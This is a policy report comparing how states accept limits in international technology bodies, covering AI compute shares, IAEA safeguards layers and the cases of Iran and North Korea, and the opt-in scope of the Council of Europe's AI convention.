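# How states join international bodies that govern emerging technologies: opting in, pooling sovereignty and forming coalitions

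## What states give up when they join, and three ways to limit it

States govern technologies together through bodies that differ in formality and scope. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, distinguishes full organisations, treaty bodies and informal groupings. Full organisations, such as the World Trade Organization, have a founding document. Treaty bodies have a narrower mandate and mainly help states carry out one agreement. Informal groupings include the G7, a club of large advanced economies. A state that joins one of these bodies usually accepts some limit on what it may do at home. It may have to admit inspectors to its reactors, close a chemical plant, refuse an export licence, or apply a rule that its own delegates voted against.

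Membership in an international body involves five choices: who may enter, which obligations bind, who decides and by what vote, how members treat outsiders, and how a member leaves. A government can give up a lot of control over one of them and almost none over another.

### The five choices

An international body may be open to every state, to the states of one region, or only to states its members invite. Broader entry rules bring more states under the same limits, but those limits are usually weaker. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expect the deepest cooperation on AI among like-minded economic and security allies, and only narrow common ground in bodies that include a broader range of countries.

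A state usually takes on treaty obligations in two steps. It signs the treaty to signal its intention to join, then ratifies it, a formal act that makes the state a party and in many countries needs a vote in parliament. Some treaties must be accepted whole, while others have parts, such as protocols, annexes and later amendments, that a party can accept or decline. Under an opt-in rule, a new obligation binds only the governments that accept it. Under an opt-out rule, it binds every member that doesn't object or declare an exception in time. The rule therefore determines whether a government too slow or divided to act is bound, whatever its preferences.

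Consensus is the safest voting rule for a wary state, because any member can block a decision. Majority voting removes that protection. Many technical bodies use weighted voting, in which members hold different numbers of votes, for example in proportion to what they invested, and a decision passes only if it reaches a quota, a set share of the votes. Under this system, a member's share of the votes can differ from its power. Suppose three members hold 50, 30 and 20 votes and the quota is 60. The largest member cannot pass anything alone, but the other two cannot pass anything without it, so it has a veto. The members with 30 and 20 votes are equally powerful, since either can reach the quota with the largest. *International AI Institutions* lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the questions that designers of an AI body have yet to settle.

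Under the general law of treaties, an agreement creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a body's voting rules cannot bind outsiders. Members can still refuse to sell an outsider equipment, refuse to buy its goods, or offer it a seat as an observer. The trade restrictions can leave a state worse off outside the body than in it.

A state's last protection is the ability to leave. Many treaties allow withdrawal after a notice period, which is one year under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A short notice period reassures a state that is considering joining, but it also makes that state's promise worth less to the other members.

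### Opt-in, pooled and coalition membership

Three combinations of these choices recur often enough to deserve names. The table gives each in its pure form.

| | Opt-in membership | Pooled sovereignty | Informal coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Usually open to many states | Existing members admit newcomers, who take on the common rules | By invitation, or by endorsing a declaration |
| Obligations | Only the obligations, protocols or amendments that the state has separately accepted | Every decision the common body takes within its defined power | Political commitments, which each member carries out through its own law |
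| Decisions | A new obligation needs each state's own acceptance | A vote, often weighted, that binds the losing side too | Consensus, with the largest members usually leading |
| Outsiders | Free of the obligations, though members may restrict trade with them | No vote and no automatic share in common facilities | May copy the policy, or meet it as an export restriction |
| Leaving | By notice, sometimes from one protocol at a time | Slow, because members must divide shared rules and property | A member stops taking part |

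The United Kingdom's participation in the European Convention on Human Rights is an example of opting in. The country is a party to the convention but is not bound by Protocol No. 12, a general ban on discrimination, because it never accepted that protocol. The European Union is the standard example of pooled sovereignty, since a government that loses a majority vote in the Council must still apply the resulting law at home. The G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers is an example of a coalition, since seven governments and the EU endorsed it without basing it on a treaty.

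Real bodies combine the three approaches. Denmark belongs to the EU, and so accepts majority decisions across most of its economic policy, but it has an opt-out from the euro. The EU, a pooled body, also takes part in the G7, an informal coalition. So a government that calls an arrangement "voluntary" or "binding" is usually describing only one of the five choices.

Coalitions have become the easier option politically. *International AI Institutions* notes that clubs such as the G7 and the OECD can often set policy faster because their members already agree on a good deal, and that US policy has been shifting from treaties to nonbinding agreements. Kerry and colleagues go further, arguing that today's many separate forums are the best fit for such a fast-changing technology and that attempts to consolidate AI governance in one body are premature. Their argument is strongest for tasks such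 as sharing test methods, where duplication does little harm. It is weaker where one state's refusal to take part undoes the others' restraint, since a network with gaps may then achieve very little.

### Why accept limits at all

The simplest reason for a state to accept limits is that other states accept them too. A government may believe that a race to build some technology endangers everyone, including itself, and still refuse to slow down alone. A common limit removes that objection, provided each side can check on the other. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper prepared with assistance from the AI model Claude, uses this reasoning to propose a binding agreement only on loss of control over the most advanced systems and on their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Shared technical standards would stay voluntary, and everything else would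 be left to national law. Stauffacher argues that rivals can negotiate rules based on what a system can do, because such rules apply identically to American, Chinese and European developers. The burden would still be unequal, since a ceiling on the largest systems would most restrict the few states able to build them, and it may also close a path that poorer states hoped to take later.

Stauffacher cites banking as a precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system and kept the rest of banking supervision national. This supports his case for a narrow scope, since states give up less under any of the three models when the subject is narrower. It gives less support to the binding treaty he proposes. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors negotiate these standards, is an informal coalition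 in this report's terms. It has no legal power over its members, who write the standards into their own law.

A second reason to join is access to technology. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and Article IV offered them a share in peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher thinks most nations would reject any binding AI agreement without a similar exchange, because the countries that already have the technology would seem to be shutting others out. He also reports that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear promise was not fully kept, which would make a similar promise about AI harder to believe. His remedies include regional computing facilities that several states fund together.

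States also join to get a voice in rules that will affect them anyway. Large markets can spread their regulation abroad without other countries' consent, because foreign firms adopt the strictest standard they face. *International AI Institutions* cites the "Brussels Effect", in which EU rules spread this way. A small state may have to live under such rules without having helped to shape them. Many states already lack a voice in AI governance. Stauffacher cites a United Nations advisory body's 2024 finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were party to none of the major international AI governance initiatives.

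### Compute: what a regulator could count

Many proposals for AI agreements would place limits on compute, meaning the chips used to train and run AI systems and the data centres that hold them. An AI chip is a processor specialised for the large amount of arithmetic this work requires. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to render images, and they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. A data centre is a building that houses thousands of these chips, along with their power supply, cooling and network. Data centres vary widely in size, and Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

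Engineers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. A regulator can set a compute threshold, a quantity of operations or chips above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Stauffacher would start his binding rules ten to a hundred times higher, at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and apply them only to systems that also demonstrate capability well beyond that of earlier systems. He aims to cover only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

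Compute is attractive to govern because it is physical. A trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, while a chip occupies a place, draws power and has passed through customs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and that chips from the American designer Nvidia account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. Inspectors would therefore know where to start counting, but the total is growing fast. The same report puts world capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. How well governing compute works in practice is a harder question, discussed under what fails when a body governs compute.

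### Which states have it

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Paris Peace Forum, November 2025) puts the United States' share of global AI compute capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The memo, written by seven institutes including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses these shares to argue that mid-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", should pool their computing infrastructure, talent and data.

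Its American and Chinese figures match an estimate by Epoch AI of where the world's GPU clusters were in May 2025. However, the Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

A newer count, of October 2026, follows the chips instead of the buildings. Epoch AI combined customs records with data on domestic production and estimated that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These are deliveries added up over more than four years, so China's 10% here and 15% in the cluster data do not amount to a measured fall. Within the new series the American share does seem to be growing: a Hindi-language explainer from the Indian news outlet ABP Live puts it at 78% of the capacity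 added in the first half of 2026, and India's share of world compute at 1.6%. A Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, repeats the 78% and adds that China has about 18% of AI chips by number, its share of computing power being lower because it relies on weaker models. (The report also places Epoch AI inside the University of Washington, which is wrong, so the 18% deserves some caution.)

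The shares change again when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate make up roughly a third of the compute in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total then. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, and a company in one country can rent a cluster in another through the cloud. Negotiators would have to decide whether a state is responsible for the chips in its territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips its developers use.

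The United States hosts more than two-thirds of the world's compute capacity, and its companies own more than two-thirds. A compute agreement without the United States would therefore leave out most of the world's capacity. An agreement that allocated votes by compute would give the United States a dominant position. The section on Intelsat, the satellite organisation whose members voted by investment, shows how dominant that position would be.

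The first cases are the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, where states choose how far their obligations reach. Members of Euratom, EuroHPC and Intelsat pool control over nuclear fuel, supercomputers and satellites respectively. COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate export controls among supplier states, while Pax Silica, led by the United States, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, led by China, are AI coalitions. Most of the older bodies deal with physical goods that have few suppliers, so they are the closest precedents for chips, and several already serve as templates for AI proposals. A draft US–China treaty and the calls that other states issued in 2026 show the same choices before any state has joined.

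## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspection accepted in layers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna helps states use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It calls these checks safeguards. A government keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. In 2025 they made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

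Those 191 states have accepted very different levels of inspection. A government can join the agency and admit no inspectors, open a few named reactors, open everything it has declared, or let inspectors look for things it has not declared. Each step needs separate consent, so safeguards are a system of opt-in membership. Several proposed AI bodies are modelled on the agency, including one discussed with the Montreal Protocol below, and states cited the agency in a call they issued in September 2026.

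### Joining the agency

Seventy states signed the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, which took effect on 29 July 1957. Members of the United Nations or its specialised agencies could join at the start by signing within 90 days and ratifying. The Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, must recommend any later applicant, and the General Conference, where every member has a seat, must approve it. About 180 states are members today.

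Members pay a share of the budget and promise to carry out the Statute in good faith. Membership alone does not create a general duty to admit inspectors, who come only when a state signs a safeguards agreement or asks the agency to help with a project. The Statute requires the agency to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States", subject to the Statute's own terms and any agreement between a state and the agency (FCDO, 1958).

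An amendment to the Statute, by contrast, applies to every member once two-thirds of the General Conference has voted for it and two-thirds of the members have formally accepted it. A member that objects may leave by written notice, but its safeguards agreements continue.

### Three kinds of safeguards agreement

The oldest kind of agreement is item-specific. It covers only a listed reactor, fuel shipment or piece of equipment, usually because a foreign supplier made inspection a condition of sale. The state keeps the rest of its nuclear programme closed to inspectors, including any weapons work. According to an article carried by Energy Jobline (2025), three states have such agreements in operation: India, Israel and Pakistan. All three have nuclear weapons, and none has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

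A comprehensive agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, and the NPT requires one from every party without nuclear weapons. The government must report its holdings, supply the design of each nuclear facility and admit inspectors regularly. It keeps the right to run a civilian programme, including uranium enrichment. In practice it also keeps much control over what inspectors see, because routine inspections take place at sites it has declared.

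The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements of some kind on 30 June 2025. Three of these have item-specific agreements and five are recognised nuclear powers, which leaves 183 with comprehensive agreements. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists four states without nuclear weapons that still had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. The first three had a duty to sign one, but South Sudan did not because it is outside the NPT.

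The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, which the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, have made voluntary offers, each listing civilian facilities from which the agency may choose some to inspect. The state keeps its military programme closed and can withdraw material from inspection. The United States and the United Kingdom made the first offers in the 1960s, while negotiating the NPT, because industrial countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspection would disadvantage only their own firms. The burden is still very unequal. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards at ten selected facilities across all five countries, according to a table by JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency.

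### An exemption for states with little to inspect

A comprehensive agreement requires a lot of paperwork from a country with no reactor. Since the 1970s, a state has been able to add a small quantities protocol if it has very little nuclear material (no more than ten tonnes of natural uranium, for example) and none of it is in a facility. The original version suspended most of the reporting and inspection rules. A government could therefore have a comprehensive agreement and still keep its nuclear activities almost completely private, so the agency had no good way to check that the quantities really were small.

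In 2005 the Board decided that this was a weakness in the system and approved a new standard text. A state that accepts it must report what it holds, tell the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and admit inspectors if asked. The Board could not impose the new text, because it needed each government's consent to change an existing protocol. Adoption was slow, and 15 states were still using the original text at the end of 2024. The IAEA reported that 86 states had protocols based on the revised text by 30 June 2025.

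The agency put some pressure on the holdouts by no longer drawing safeguards conclusions about them. According to the IAEA, in 2024 Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone moved to the revised text, and Bolivia and Saudi Arabia gave up their protocols.

### The Additional Protocol

Iraq exposed the main weakness of comprehensive agreements. It was under one throughout the 1980s, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material while the government ran a secret weapons programme. The full extent of that programme emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War.

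In 1997 the Board approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors gain "complementary access", which lets them visit at short notice, usually 24 hours, to check that the declarations are complete. They may take environmental samples, which can reveal microscopic particles of uranium. The government can still shield commercial secrets during a visit, and the agency must give a reason for visiting an undeclared location.

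The NPT does not require the Additional Protocol. On 30 June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, of which 138 also had comprehensive agreements. The other six are the five recognised nuclear powers and India, which have narrower versions. Another 45 states have a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol.

The difference between the layers is clearest in what the agency could conclude about each group for 2024. JAEA's table gives these results:

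| What the state had accepted | States | What the agency could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
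| Comprehensive agreement with an original small quantities protocol | 15 | Nothing |
| Voluntary offer | 5 | Material at the selected facilities remained in peaceful use, or the state had withdrawn it as its agreement allows |
| Item-specific agreement | 3 | The listed items remained in peaceful use |

For 61 states, the Additional Protocol had not yet led to a stronger conclusion than the comprehensive agreement alone. Ruling out hidden activity takes years of evaluation, even when a government cooperates.

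The protocol has also let inspectors find things that routine inspection would probably have missed. In 2019 and 2020 they used complementary access at three undeclared places in Iran (Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad) and found man-made uranium particles at each, according to Director General Rafael Grossi's June 2025 statement to the IAEA Board.

### Who sits on the Board

The Board approves safeguards agreements, judges whether a state has broken one, and can report that state to the UN Security Council. It has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them: the ten states it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading state from each region not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms.

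*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the agency's archives to trace how this came about. An early draft of the Statute reserved ten of 16 Board seats for the main contributors and producers of nuclear material. Israel complained that no other major organisation used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body. India's delegate warned that domination by a few industrial countries would create a colonial situation in the atomic age. Belgium, then a major producer of uranium, replied that without the producers there would be no agency. India benefited from the compromise because it received a designated seat on the first Board as the most advanced state in South Asia.

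African states did worse. In 1961 the General Conference voted to add seats to the Board to better represent Africa and the Middle East, but then failed to elect the African candidate standing that year. The Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend as non-voting observers, which some governors called "second-class membership". Later expansions helped, but a 1999 amendment to enlarge the Board again has still not come into force because too few members have accepted it.

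By the end of the 1960s the United States was describing the designated seats as "11 de facto permanent members". The main attraction for a large nuclear state is that it takes part in every judgement about other countries' compliance without ever having to win an election. But it has no veto. Under the rules reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), each governor has one vote and a simple majority settles most questions, though the budget needs two-thirds. China and Russia were outvoted on Iran in September 2026. They do have a veto in the Security Council, which must act before the Board's finding can lead to UN sanctions.

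### Iran: a layer applied but never ratified

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1974. It signed the Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003, after the exposure of undeclared nuclear sites, and began applying it at once without ratifying it. It stopped in February 2006, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. It started again in January 2016 under its nuclear deal with six powers, and stopped again in February 2021, after the United States left the deal and restored sanctions. Because Iran never ratified the protocol, it could drop the deepest layer of inspection twice without giving notice under any treaty, although Security Council resolutions had called on it to ratify.

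The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board dated 4 June, states that the agency has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and cannot say how many centrifuges the country has. Iran also stopped applying a rule that requires a state to supply a new facility's design as soon as it decides to build. Under the older rule, it could wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency regards the newer rule as a binding part of the comprehensive agreement. Among states that have such an agreement and significant nuclear activities, only Iran does not apply the rule. In a layered system, states and inspectors can therefore disagree about which layers are optional.

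On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation, with 221 of the 223 members present voting in favour, according to Mehr News Agency's *الانسحاب من معاهدة حظر الانتشار النووي*. The law's conditions for resuming cooperation included security for nuclear sites and scientists and recognition of a right to enrich uranium. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

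In September 2025 the IAEA's director general and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for restarting inspections. Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the agency's Board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel began further attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026.

Before the first attacks, the agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. It no longer knows how much there is or where. Iran's ambassador to the agency has said that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible". That may well be true, but it does not explain the lack of inspections elsewhere. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities were unharmed in the June 2025 attacks, yet the June 2026 report records inspectors visiting only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.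 Iran argues more broadly that normal inspection cannot resume anywhere while the country remains under threat.

In June 2026 the Board demanded access to Iran's nuclear facilities and an account of its stockpile, Israel National News reported in *IAEA board approves resolution demanding access to Iranian nuclear facilities* (2026). On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. A similar referral in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions, but the Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), judges action unlikely this time because Russia and China can veto it.

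Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September, but little else had changed by late November. In its report of 13 November, the agency again said it could not verify the stockpile or rule out diversion, according to the text published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The Iranian outlet adds, fairly, that this does not prove any diversion took place. Iran, China and Russia then told the Board that full inspection depends on an end to attacks and credible assurances against new ones, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. Grossi has instead proposed "gradual, technical steps", JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports.

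Iran has not left the treaty, though many of its politicians want to. UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, citing Al Jazeera, reports ten withdrawal proposals in parliament. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said on 1 November that Iran remained a member and kept its commitments, according to Khatiri (2026), *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. Later that month, the head of parliament's national security committee said members could pass a withdrawal law very quickly if the leadership decided on one, Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* reports.

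### North Korea and the three months' notice

Iran could withdraw from the NPT under Article X, which lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are, but no court or committee has to accept the explanation.

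North Korea is the only state to have announced withdrawal from the NPT. It joined the treaty in 1985 but brought its comprehensive agreement into force only in 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 it resigned from the agency, which did not end its duties under the treaty.

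On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It argued that all but one day of the notice period had already run in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, but the question soon mattered little in practice. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. In November 2026, Grossi told the Board that the country was still expanding its uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

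The three months' notice required to leave the NPT gives other governments little time to respond. A worse defect is that a comprehensive agreement lasts only as long as the state remains in the treaty. A government can therefore build enrichment plants under inspection, learn to run them, and then lawfully end the inspections by leaving. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed in resolution 1887 that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed while a party, but this doesn't cover capabilities it acquired legally.

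### Taiwan: inspected without being a member

Taiwan's government held China's place in the agency until December 1971, when the Board recognised the People's Republic as China's representative. The decision left Taiwan with an active nuclear programme but no seat. Ending inspections there as well would have been the worst outcome for everyone concerned about nuclear weapons.

An agreement concluded the same month among the agency, the authorities in Taipei and the United States avoided this. The United States had supplied much of Taiwan's nuclear equipment and fuel and had its own right to inspect them. The agency carries out the inspections, backed by those American rights. Taiwan later also accepted the measures of the Additional Protocol. The agency does all this without treating Taiwan as a state, and Taiwan has no vote on the rules it follows.

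The arrangement relied heavily on American leverage. Taiwan depended on the United States for its security as well as its reactors, and in 1988 Washington pressed it into closing a research reactor that it suspected of serving a weapons programme. The arrangement may be harder to copy where no single supplier has that much influence, but it is still relevant to any agreement on compute because the chipmaker TSMC has its main plants in Taiwan.

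### Does layering work?

The argument for layers is that more states join. If the agency had demanded the deepest inspection from the start, India, Israel, Pakistan and the nuclear powers would almost certainly have stayed out, and many smaller governments would have hesitated. Instead they joined on easy terms, and many accepted more inspection later. No state had an Additional Protocol before 1997, and 144 had one in force by mid-2025. Timor-Leste took nearly all these steps at once in 2024, when it brought into force a comprehensive agreement, a revised small quantities protocol and an Additional Protocol. But some of this progress came from diplomatic pressure and suppliers' conditions, so it would be a mistake to expect states to deepen their commitments simply because time passes.

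Accepting inspection in layers lets the states of most concern decline the deepest one, as Iran and North Korea did. The 45 states without the protocol in mid-2025 also included Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Suppliers do not always insist on it. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that a proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. If the deal goes through on those terms, it will be harder to persuade Saudi Arabia's neighbours to accept deeper inspection.

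Defenders of layering reply that when most states accept a deeper inspection, a government that refuses it draws attention, and others can watch it more closely or refuse to sell it equipment. This argument has some merit, but refusal is an unreliable sign of trouble. Most of the 45 have little nuclear activity to hide, and Brazil objects to taking on more duties while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Withdrawing access already granted, as Iran did in 2021, is much stronger evidence, though other states still could not tell from it how many centrifuges Iran went on to build.

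The attacks of 2025 and 2026 may make refusal even harder to interpret. One Iranian member of parliament, quoted by Mehr News Agency, argued that NPT membership had opened the country to enemy influence and that Grossi's visits had seriously damaged it. Whether or not he is right, a government that believes inspections help an attacker choose targets has a reason to refuse them even if it has nothing to hide.

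## The Council of Europe AI convention: choosing how far a treaty reaches

Parties to the Council of Europe's AI treaty choose whose use of AI it covers, much as states in the nuclear agency choose how much inspectors may examine. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and is the first binding international treaty on AI.

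The Council of Europe's convention (2024) obliges governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It bans no technology and sets no compute threshold. Every party must follow the same rules for AI in government, but each decides whether to apply those rules to private companies too.

### What binds every party

Article 3 applies the whole convention to AI used by public authorities and by private firms acting for them. The Council of Europe's explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, defines "public authority" as any public body, from a ministry to a town council, and any private person exercising official powers. A company that runs a benefits system under a government contract is therefore covered.

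Each party must have measures to protect privacy and equal treatment, make AI systems adequately transparent and ensure that someone is accountable for the harm those systems cause. People whose rights a system may significantly affect must be able to complain to an authority and have enough information to contest decisions made using the system. Parties must also assess the risks of AI systems, require testing before first use where appropriate, and consider whether to ban some uses.

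These duties leave governments considerable discretion. According to the explanatory report, the treaty creates no new human rights, and a party may meet its obligations through existing laws or even non-binding guidance. Each party sets up its own independent oversight body. Each party must also report to the Conference of the Parties, which includes all parties, within two years of joining. The Conference can only make recommendations, and the convention provides for no inspectors or penalties.

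### The declaration on private companies

A party must also "address risks and impacts" from companies that act on their own account. When it signs or ratifies the treaty, it must declare how it will do so. It can apply the treaty's main obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures need not include new legislation and may be voluntary.

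Hoxtell's interview-based study *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) calls this choice an opt-in, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* calls it an opt-out. The confusion is understandable because the text has no default, and a party must name one of the two options. The arrangement is closer to opt-in membership as defined here, since the full obligations apply to companies only where a government has accepted them, though no party may ignore companies altogether.

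A party can amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expected that governments choosing other measures would develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolved. But the text does not stop a party that has applied the full obligations to companies from withdrawing them.

Parties have two smaller ways to limit the treaty's scope. They may specify the territory it covers, and a federal state may reserve the right to apply it in line with the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states. The central government must still comply, but on subjects that the constituent states control, it need only encourage them to act. The convention permits no other reservation.

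### What is exempt

The convention does not apply to national defence, which is outside the Council of Europe's remit. A party also need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. This exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, so it can cover a private contractor working for an intelligence service. The treaty still applies to ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

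The treaty also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A company could therefore train a frontier model and test it internally for months without the treaty applying, even in a country that has extended the treaty's obligations to companies. According to the explanatory report, the system should in principle comply once the company makes it available, including in its design.

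### How the choice arose

A Council of Europe committee began work on the treaty in 2022. All 46 member states had a vote, and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part without one.

Hoxtell reports that the United States made clear from the start that it could accept binding rules only on public-sector use of AI. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023, during the talks, applied largely to federal agencies. A treaty that covered companies would have required the administration to promise something it might have lacked the legal power to deliver.

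In June 2023 American negotiators proposed that the treaty cover only public bodies unless a party declared otherwise, according to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023). The United Kingdom, Canada and Israel backed limiting the treaty to public bodies, and Japan later did too. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default but let each state exempt them. Either rule would have let a government leave its companies out, but under the American version it could do so by staying silent, which Euractiv thought would spare the government considerable public embarrassment.

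The talks reached a stalemate in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The EU could not easily resist because its members were divided. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty* lists Germany, France, Spain and four others as willing to accept a narrower scope in return for wider membership. A narrower treaty would change little within those countries, because the EU's AI Act was going to regulate companies there anyway.

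Negotiators agreed on the final text in March 2024. The Commission secured the requirement that every party state its choice, but the United States largely got its way on companies without having a vote, because other governments valued its signature so highly. Money may also have helped. An anonymous source told Euractiv that the Council of Europe hoped Washington would pay to promote the treaty.

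The two sides swapped positions on national security. According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to cover security uses, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on those uses. EU member states, which had insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act, gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty, and this time the United States conceded.

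### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, lists 21 signatories and one ratification as of 23 October 2026, so the convention was not in force on that date. Even if four more signatories had ratified it the next day, it would not have taken effect until 1 February 2027.

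| Signatory | Signed | Ratified | Declaration on private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | September 2024 | 15 May 2026 | Will apply the obligations, through the AI Act |
| Norway | September 2024 | No | Will apply the obligations |
| Ukraine | May 2025 | No | Will take other appropriate measures |
| Israel, United Kingdom, United States | September 2024 | No | None yet |
| Canada, Japan | February 2025 | No | None yet |
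| 13 other states | September 2024 to June 2026 | No | None yet |

The EU ratified the convention after the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua reported. Its ratification counts towards the five needed for the convention to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member.

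The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, called on member states to apply the treaty fully to companies, according to Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls for comprehensive application*. The EU's declaration does this for its 27 countries. Of the 15 Council members that have signed for themselves, only Norway has promised to do so. Thirteen have made no declaration, which the treaty does not require until they ratify.

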